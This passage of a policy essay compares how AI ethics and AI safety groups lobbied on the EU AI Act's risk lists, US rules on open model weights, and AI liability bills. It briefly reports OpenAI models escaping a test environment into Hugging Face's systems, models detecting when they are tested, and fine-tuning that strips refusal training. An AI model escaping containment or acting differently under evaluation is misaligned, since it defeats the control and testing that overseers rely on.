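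The Future of Life Institute updated its demands that July in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). The paper commented on the versions of the rules that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were negotiating. The table compares the April brief with the institute's two papers.

| Clause | April 2023 brief | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of general-purpose AI | Broad, including models that could help allocate welfare benefits | Broad, including systems that plan and act |
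| Main responsibility | Original developer | Original developer |
| Firms that adapt a model | Answer for their own use of it | Answer for high-risk uses and major changes |
| Exemption by disclaimer | Remove it | Remove it |
| Training data | Developers answer for how they collect and label it | Rules on data governance |
| Checks before release | Rigorous scrutiny, without narrow benchmarks | Certification by accredited outside auditors |
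| Checks on customers | No proposal | Throughout the product's life |
| Plans for future systems | No proposal | Developers tell the regulator |

The disclaimer clause in the Council's version would have freed a developer from its duties if the developer's instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and it had no good reason to expect misuse. Both groups called this a loophole for large companies. Gebru and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data.

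The two groups wanted nearly the same law on who should bear the duties. They differed most on testing. Brakel and Uuk wanted auditors to use a range of benchmarks, including tests for dangerous capabilities, before certifying a system. Gebru and colleagues warned that narrow benchmarks could reduce scrutiny to a box-ticking exercise and miss error rates that differ between groups, like those reported in *Gender Shades*. A law could satisfy both by requiring outside audits without prescribing the tests, although someone would eventually have to decide what counts as passing.

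Their reasons overlapped as well. Brakel and Uuk cited discrimination and disinformation, and added that AI could help small groups build chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. The April brief does not mention weapons. It puts more weight on mass scraping of people's images without consent and on large companies that profit from a model while passing responsibility to their customers. It also sets aside deeper objections to the act, such as its reliance on standard-setting bodies. Stix and Maas had recommended a similar method, in which people agree on a rule without settling their principles. The stated reasons are weaker evidence of agreement than the proposed duties, because lobbyists choose arguments they expect their audience to accept.

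Both sides won their main demand. The final act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The institute did not get compulsory certification or customer checks. Gebru and colleagues had wanted scrutiny before release for all general-purpose AI, but for most models the act requires only the documentation, copyright policy and training summary.

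### Which risks count as systemic

The act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *Top 10 impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that an explanatory passage in the act mentions discriminatory content as well as chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Each community could therefore find its concerns in the law.

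Independent experts worked out the details in a Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the final chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One of them, Markus Anderljung, had signed the April 2023 brief.

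| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale manipulation | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
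| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Company decides whether it is systemic |
| Loss of privacy | Optional | Company decides whether it is systemic | Company decides whether it is systemic |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still included discrimination in its required list of risks. The drafters gave a reason similar to the Future of Life Institute's 2022 argument that a biased model could pass illegal discrimination on to many products. In March 2025 they moved fundamental rights to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

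Rights groups objected at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had read the word "specific" too strictly. Suppose a frontier model ranks applicants with Turkish names below equally qualified applicants with German names. If older and weaker models do the same, the bias is not a systemic risk on the strict reading, however many people it harms, because it does not come from the newest capabilities. Help with a biological weapon clearly is a systemic risk on that reading, because only the most capable models can give much of it.

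The strict reading fits the word "specific", but under it the act's reference to fundamental rights would cover few violations other than the manipulation of voters. CDT could also reply that employers will trust only a very capable model to rank a million applicants, so the scale of the harm does depend on advanced capabilities.

Other groups made broader complaints. In *EU AI Act* (2025), WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, said the March changes undermined fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the draft had moved further from the spirit of the act. Hugging Face hosts open models, and its policy director had signed the April 2023 brief. In its own *EU AI Act*, the company objected to the list of required risks but welcomed regular updates to the Code, which would let developers focus on immediate concerns instead of predicting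 technology years ahead.

That last argument has since become much weaker against two of the required risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that involved both. The incident doesn't weaken the case for adding discrimination to the required risks.

It is less clear what safety organisations said about the March list. The most detailed evidence of what one of them wanted is Brakel and Uuk's 2023 paper, which supports a broad list. They asked auditors to examine weapons and dangerous capabilities, but also unethical behaviour and harm to "society as a whole". The December draft had listed discrimination alongside loss of control without dropping any danger that safety researchers care about. The two communities' lists were therefore compatible, and the dispute was about how many risks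 companies should have to study.

### What a company can skip

Once a risk counts as systemic, a company that follows the Code must describe how it could happen, collect evidence, test the model and estimate the danger. It must also decide how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards if the risk exceeds that level, watch for problems after release and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For the four required risks, these duties apply automatically.

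The company first decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues include non-discrimination among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when they list possible risks, which is firmer than the March wording, "potential consideration". They also list "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of other risks. But a company can conclude that biased rankings are not specific to high-impact capabilities, in which case the remaining steps no longer apply.

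In the example of the Turkish and German names, if the rules made bias a required risk, the developer would have to test the model, perhaps with pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and say how large a gap it would accept. If the rules left the risk to the developer's judgment, the developer could write a page explaining that older models have the same bias. The AI Office could challenge that explanation, but disputing a judgment is harder than pointing to a missing test.

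In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks that the developer had identified. If a developer had not selected a risk, it could also refuse to give European firms information about it. The recruitment firm would then be responsible for a bias it could not investigate properly, as it was in 2021. A sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on METR's website follows the Code's division, describing the four required risks as "primary" and having the company identify any others.

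A defender of the short list could reply that discrimination depends on how a customer uses a model, so the act's separate rules on hiring and other high-risk uses are better suited to address it. The British government made a similar argument when its AI institute dropped bias from its work. Both arguments depend on how well the other rules work, and the EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk uses.

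### The computing threshold

The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, so some models face the heavier European duties but not those of either state.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, though it is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

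The 2023 submissions predate the threshold, but both sides made arguments that count against it. Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to cover ordinary statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data or allocate benefits. Such a model can harm many people with a tiny fraction of the computation the threshold specifies. Brakel and Uuk did not want the definition to depend on "broad data at scale", because developers might later train models in simulated environments with less data. A computation threshold has the same weakness, since a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below it. Brakel and Uuk also thought that separate classes with different burdens would encourage companies to arrange their business to stay in the lighter one.

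The threshold has a practical advantage over these alternatives, because a developer can calculate the number before anyone has tested the model. It is also only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it. That power can cover a small chatbot that millions of people rely on, but not a benefits formula, which is not a general-purpose model under the act.

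### What is in force at the end of 2026

In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act and may face closer scrutiny, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. xAI therefore still has to meet the act's transparency and copyright duties, which matter most to ethics researchers.

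The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

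Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, a small staff for such large powers. The best practical argument for a short list of required risks is that a team of that size would struggle to check a fifth one for every frontier model. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

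The breach of Hugging Face showed how much the Commission had depended on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, firms that build on these models and whistleblowers.

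A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable for the rest of the act. The rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. Ethics researchers have lost the most from this delay because these rules were supposed to deal with discrimination. The Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI.

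Other rules against present harms have gone ahead. Gao reports that the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Since August, companies have also had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, although systems already on the market had until December to add the marks. European law therefore now requires watermarking, one of the few proposals that the pause letter and DAIR's reply both endorsed in March 2023.

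### What the consultation record leaves out

Drafts and submissions show what people asked for in public and when the text changed, but seldom who caused a change. For example, SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reports that on 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament called for new rules on powerful general-purpose AI. Their letter came after both the pause letter and the April brief, so either or neither could have influenced them.

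A bigger gap is that written comments don't show what people said in private meetings. The Commission offered model developers and national governments dedicated workshops on the March 2025 draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters also planned to invite civil society groups to additional workshops. Gebru and colleagues had already cited a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, on technology companies' "covert defanging" of the act.

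The removal of discrimination from the required list could have several explanations. Developers had an interest in fewer compulsory tests. Governments may have preferred to leave the subject to the rules on high-risk uses. The drafters also had their own criteria, which in December favoured risks that developers can assess themselves and that some already test for. Dangerous-capability evaluations fit these criteria better than tests for discrimination, which depend more on what customers do with a model. Nothing in the public record shows that safety organisations asked for the removal.

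## Submissions on releasing model weights

Open weights divide people more sharply than most subjects the two communities have lobbied on, because a company has to choose between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. It doesn't have to choose between testing for discrimination and testing for dangerous capabilities. The dispute is partly about values, such as how to weigh a rare disaster against concentrated power, and partly about what people can do with a published model.

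In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights. It received 332 comments. Organisations close to each community answered the same questions, so their positions are unusually easy to compare.

### What publication changes

With published weights, a hospital can adapt a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer, and a start-up can build a product on it without worrying that the developer will cut off access.

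Releasing weights also helps outside researchers. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) described a study in which GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because one required the model's probability for every adjective on a list, and OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely words.

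A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, see what people do with them or stop users from removing the safeguards. CDT cited an experiment in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 harmful examples undid much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The same method worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, so keeping weights secret doesn't guarantee safety. But a company that offers fine-tuning can at least inspect the examples and close the customer's account.

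### Two papers that framed the argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

Seger and colleagues argued mainly that AI differs from ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, volunteers can fix it and most users install the fix, so openness tends to help defenders. Flaws in AI models are harder to find and fix, and a criminal who wants a model's dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old version. They suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages, giving vetted researchers deeper access and letting the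 public influence how companies govern AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most warnings about open models did not consider what people could already do without them. Showing that a model can explain how a virus spreads isn't enough if Wikipedia explains it too. They proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add to what already exists. They found that six of the seven earlier studies they checked had not fully done this, but added that this did not make those studies wrong.

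Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That gives them an interest in the answer, but their method can also produce results that count against open models.

### The marginal-risk method, applied to phishing

Suppose a gang emails people, pretending to be their employer, and asks for a password. The invented figures below illustrate the method's six steps.

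1. Describe the threat. The attackers are a few people with ordinary computers, and they tailor each email to its recipient. A state intelligence agency would need a separate analysis.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Writing by hand, the gang sends 1,000 emails a month.
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters stop 95% of the emails, and one in ten people who receive one gives up a password.
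4. Estimate what the open model adds. The gang could also misuse a closed model, though the company would sometimes close its accounts.

| The gang's tool | Emails sent | Emails that arrive | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Closed model | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Open model | 5,000 | 250 | 25 |

5. Ask how easily defences could improve. If better filters stopped 98% of the emails, the open model would lead to 10 victims and the closed model to 8.
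6. State the assumptions. These figures assume that filters catch AI-written emails as often as human ones, and that people are no likelier to believe them.

The answer depends heavily on the comparison in step four. The open model adds 20 victims compared with no AI, but only five compared with a closed model. Someone who wants to restrict all powerful AI will care about the first number, while a lawmaker deciding whether to restrict open weights specifically needs the second.

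Kapoor and colleagues used phishing as an example of a threat that existing defences address well, since filters can catch an email whether a person or a model wrote it. NTIA was more concerned in its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It thought phishing and similar tricks might be where open models gave cyber attackers the most extra help in the near term.

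Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk from two threats. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

### Why a small risk today may not reassure

The usual objection to the marginal risk argument is that a result for one model is little evidence about the next. We can learn almost nothing about a model that can plan and correct laboratory work from one that can't help an amateur make a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, and acknowledged that their method can't detect dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover, which they called speculative, although many safety researchers fear it most.

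Comparing each new model only with the last creates a second problem. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%. Each looks harmless, but together they raise the risk by 63%. NTIA's definition of marginal risk is open to this objection because it counts only the risk that future models add to those already public. The agency did say that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. A regulator could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

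### What the two sides told the department

The safety side's most detailed answer came from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2024) wrote that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe and that it mainly wanted to set a precedent for later ones. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) similarly asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when such models would arrive.

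Rights groups focused more on the benefits. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center emphasised that open weights may lead to more independent evaluation. New America's Open Technology Institute wanted a thriving supply of open models to offset the power of a few companies.

| Question | MIRI | CDT |
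|---|---|---|
| Do current models justify restrictions? | Probably not | No; the evidence is too weak |
| Does openness help research? | Yes, including research on safety | Yes, and thorough audits depend on it |
| Do safeguards survive publication? | No; users can remove them cheaply | They are fragile in closed models too |
| When should weights be public? | When there is good reason to believe they won't cause significant harm | Unless there is evidence of a substantial added risk |

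The first two rows show more agreement than the public quarrel suggests. The real dispute, in the last row, is over what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. If tests give no clear answer, MIRI's rule requires the developer to keep the weights secret, while CDT's allows it to publish them.

Each rule has a serious weakness. MIRI believes that no current test can establish the limits of what a model can do, so its rule could block every powerful model, including harmless ones. CDT's rule may act too late, because evidence of a danger may appear only after the weights are public. MIRI can argue that a government can reverse a mistaken ban, unlike a mistaken release. But while the ban lasts, researchers may miss flaws that they would have found with the weights, and the leading companies may gain a position that later rivals can't challenge.

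CDT also demanded evidence first on legal grounds, because it thought the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit restrictions on publishing models. Kapoor and colleagues warned that open developers could hardly meet requirements to control how others use their models. The same objection came up again in the debate over California's SB 1047.

### A submission from both communities

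The AI Policy and Governance Working Group tried to find a position between the two rules. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) has 23 signatories, including the ethics researchers Solon Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. Ben Garfinkel, who had worked on the paper by Seger and colleagues, and Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the paper on marginal risk, also signed.

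They recommended "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release. They opposed wholesale restrictions and wanted policy to lean towards openness. Developers would have to give testers certain information, and a shared database would record flaws so that other companies could check their own models for the same flaws.

This agreement is more useful than the FAccT statement of 2023 because a government could act on it. It still doesn't settle the hardest case, because the signatories never specified which test result should stop a release, or who would decide if the results were unclear. A supporter of MIRI's rule and a supporter of CDT's could both sign it and then disagree about whether to release the first difficult model.

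### Misuse and concentrated power

The two communities don't divide neatly over openness. The best-documented harm from open models is image-based sexual abuse, which ethics researchers have long studied. NTIA found that open image models had made it cheap and easy to create sexual images of real people, including children, and that the volume of these images threatened to overwhelm the police. Women and teenagers suffer most. Closed models can produce such images too, as happened with fakes of the singer Taylor Swift in 2024, but their owners can block requests.

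Anyone who wants open weights so that outsiders can check for bias therefore has to accept that open weights also help abusers. Alondra Nelson and Rumman Chowdhury, who are better known for work on present harms than on extinction, are among the co-authors of the marginal-risk paper. The paper concludes that it's too late to stop the spread of the basic image models, many of which run on a laptop. It recommends targeting versions that people have trained specifically for abuse, and the sites that distribute the images.

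Many safety researchers need open weights because they can't study a model's internal activity through a chat window, a point Casper and colleagues made about audits. Researchers have also used an open model to find attacks to try on GPT-4. MIRI called this kind of research an important reason to make current models more open, though it hoped to find other ways to give researchers access to future models.

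Safety researchers may also fear what a few companies could do with very powerful AI. Hendrycks and Tallinn signed the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's warning that a few firms' hold on data, computing power and expertise could give them disproportionate control. A model that obeys its owner perfectly would make this problem worse.

Open weights are less certain to solve it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Free weights let a small company use such a model without that expense, but they don't give it the chips, data or staff to build the next one, so it still depends on a larger company's willingness to publish. NTIA warned that open weights could create an appearance of competition while a few companies kept most of the resources.

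### What the department concluded

NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence either to restrict open weights then or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and act if a model crossed one. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's broad approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). Safety groups also had some reason to welcome it, because it left open the restrictions they cared about most, those on future models.

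The plan had two weaknesses. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Its instructions also covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but the image models behind the clearest marginal risk are much smaller. A rule based on the official definition would not have covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters and which people have used to make child abuse images.

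NTIA also proposed watching the best closed models for early warnings, since open models would probably gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". MIRI had estimated it at about two years, based on the 21 months between GPT-3.5 and an open model of similar ability. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay.

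### Open models at the end of 2026

Open models now trail closed ones by a matter of months, so a government that notices a danger in a closed model has little time to pass a law before an open model has the same ability. An American law might not be enough, because the strongest open models come from China. NTIA had already noted that the risks would remain if other countries did not restrict publication.

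In a recent example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model. NTIA had suggested in 2024 that reducing a model's ability to produce dangerous information before its release might help, though it noted that little was known about which safeguards work best.

Filtering a model's training data is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse, since anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model again. But filtering can't remove everything an attacker could use, because skill at ordinary programming also helps with hacking.

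As with the phishing gang, the marginal risk of such a model depends on what we compare it with. Compared with the best closed models, it may add little risk from a criminal who can get around their safeguards, but much more from one whose account the company would close. We can't learn from a test score how many criminals are in each group.

Recent research hasn't filled this gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that even a good comparison on release day can't settle the question, because people keep modifying models afterwards and the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

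The evidence on abusive images was already strong in 2024. For cyberattacks, the low estimate from that year is no longer reliable. It covered only the search for software flaws, and it assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could stop its own models, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model with the same skills. In a controlled trial, researchers could give attackers the new open model, the previous one or a monitored closed model, and compare how far each group got into a test network. The results would help MIRI and CDT agree on the size of the risk, though they could still disagree about how much to accept.

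## Positions on liability and licensing bills

When lawmakers can't measure a risk in advance, they can hold companies liable for the damage afterwards or require them to get a license first. The pause letter and DAIR's reply both called for liability in 2023, one of the few demands they shared. But liability can mean several different rules, and a rule that helps one kind of victim may do nothing for another.

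### Who pays, and what a victim has to prove

Under negligence law, a victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $1 million test would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage, the expected harm was $5 million, and a company that skipped the test was probably negligent.

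Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. For example, a company that demolishes buildings with explosives must pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should apply this rule to advanced AI because some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, argues that it is fairer for the companies that expect vast revenues from AI to carry the risk than for society to do so.

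Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. American courts have long been unsure whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI over her son's suicide.

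A victim also has to decide whom to sue. The developer builds an AI system and the deployer uses it on other people. When an employer buys a program to rank applicants, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Derek Mobley, who blames Workday's screening software for more than 100 job rejections, sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

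### A thousand rejected applicants

Suppose a faulty screening program rejects 1,000 qualified people, each of whom would otherwise have had a one-in-ten chance of getting a job worth $30,000 to them. The program therefore deprives about 100 people of a job and does about $3 million of damage.

None of these applicants can easily win in court. A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss, and each applicant had a 90% chance of missing out anyway. The average loss is $3,000, which is less than a lawyer would charge. Most of the applicants don't know that a program rejected them. They also lack the evidence, because the employer has the rankings and the developer has the model and its test results.

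The first remedy is disclosure. The law could make employers tell applicants about the program, and it could let courts order both companies to hand over their records. The second is a presumption of fault. If the employer can't produce the records, the court assumes it was careless unless the employer proves otherwise. This is a little unfair to a careful employer that keeps poor records, but employers are in a better position to keep records than applicants are.

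Even if a court presumes that an employer was careless, a rejected applicant must still prove that the carelessness is why they weren't hired, because the employer might have chosen someone else anyway. A court could solve this by also presuming cause, by awarding each applicant $3,000 for the lost chance, or by letting all 1,000 applicants sue together. Strict liability alone would help little, because applicants would still have to prove cause even though they no longer had to prove carelessness.

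### A company that can't pay

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million. The developer has $500 million in assets and can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is at most $5 million.

If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $6 million, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the safeguard would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A stricter liability rule wouldn't change this, because the developer could already be liable for all of the harm and still be unable to pay for it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

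One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the developer had to insure itself for the full $2 billion, a fair premium would be about $20 million before the insurer's costs. A large discount for using the safeguard would make the safeguard worth buying. But the insurer has to know that the risk is about 1% and not 0.01% or 10%, and nobody has the claims history to work that out. Insurance also wouldn't work for the largest harms, because no insurer could cover a pandemic and nobody would be left to make a claim after an extinction.

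To use lawsuits without relying on insurers, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, damages leave $15 million of the expected harm unpaid. If the same carelessness also carried a 10% chance of a minor accident, a court could cover that amount by adding $150 million to the damages for the minor accident, which the developer could afford. The proposal is clever, but it depends on courts telling a near miss from an ordinary bug and on the minor accident happening first.

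The other remedy is to require companies to meet conditions before release, such as passing a test, undergoing an outside audit or obtaining a licence. These requirements work even if the company is bankrupt by the time anyone is hurt.

An ethics researcher who asks for disclosure and a safety researcher who asks for insurance may both be right about the case they have in mind. Insurance would do little for the rejected applicants, because an employer that never loses a case has nothing to insure against. The judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes, would remain largely unsolved by disclosure.

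The cases aren't completely separate, though. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. If the developer can't tell whose agent broke in, a smaller victim with no forensic team has little chance of finding out, so victims of an attack may need good records too.

### How SB 1047 divided people

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such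 harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year.

The state's attorney general could have sued for damages and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million. A company's ability to pay would also have limited what lawsuits could recover, so the bill depended mostly on the duties it imposed before release.

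| Position | Who took it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Project Action | Tests before release; a public computing cluster |
| Supported | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the National Organization for Women | Companies should not decide alone how much risk to take |
| Mild support after changes | Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh the costs |
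| Raised concerns | Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Harm to open models |
| Opposed | OpenAI, Google, Meta; the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng | Harm to innovation; some preferred federal rules |

Positions on the bill did not follow the divide between the two communities. Of its three sponsors, only the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation was a typical safety organisation. Encode had campaigned against algorithmic bias, and Economic Security Project Action works on corporate power. The opponents included Hugging Face, whose policy director had signed the April 2023 brief on Europe's AI Act alongside Gebru and Hendrycks, and EleutherAI, which builds open models and does technical research that safety researchers use.

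The companies that publicly worry about catastrophe did not agree either. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, and two of its former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly contradicted it. In July, Anthropic asked for a narrower bill that would punish companies for actual catastrophes and do much less to enforce standards in advance. After Wiener accepted many of its changes, including tighter limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's request because it put more weight on payment after a disaster, where deterrence is weakest, as the attack example shows.

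Ethics research institutes were much less visible in this debate. They may have opposed the bill, or they may have had no objection but other priorities. In the same session, the legislature considered AB 2930, which would have required companies to test automated decision tools for discrimination and notify the people affected. That bill would have addressed the hiring case far better, but it died at the end of August without a final vote.

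Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving two main reasons in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

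The first reason has some merit, since a computing threshold is a crude measure of danger. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left even the largest without these duties. The second reason is close to many ethics researchers' view that an AI system's risk depends on its use. Newsom could have made this argument more persuasively if the legislature had sent him AB 2930, which dealt with such uses.

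According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy was part of the reason later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both resulted from that shift.

### Proposals that changed what victims must prove

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue developers in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The senators introduced the bill shortly after parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves.

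The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, was much closer to what the rejected applicants need. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. If a victim proved fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

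The EU's new product liability directive extends strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not discrimination. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can therefore rely on it, but a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory hiring program can't.

Senator Cynthia Lummis took a quite different approach with the RISE Act, which she proposed in June 2025. It was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield from lawsuits with a duty to publish details of a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield would have applied when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used AI in their work. This kind of shield is also called a safe harbour, but it protects developers, unlike the safe harbours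 that protect outside testers.

| Proposal | Rejected applicants | Victims of the $2 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A possible claim, but still a problem of proof | A claim if the model was defective, up to what the developer can pay |
| AI Liability Directive | Court-ordered evidence and presumptions | Some help with proof, none with the developer's lack of money |
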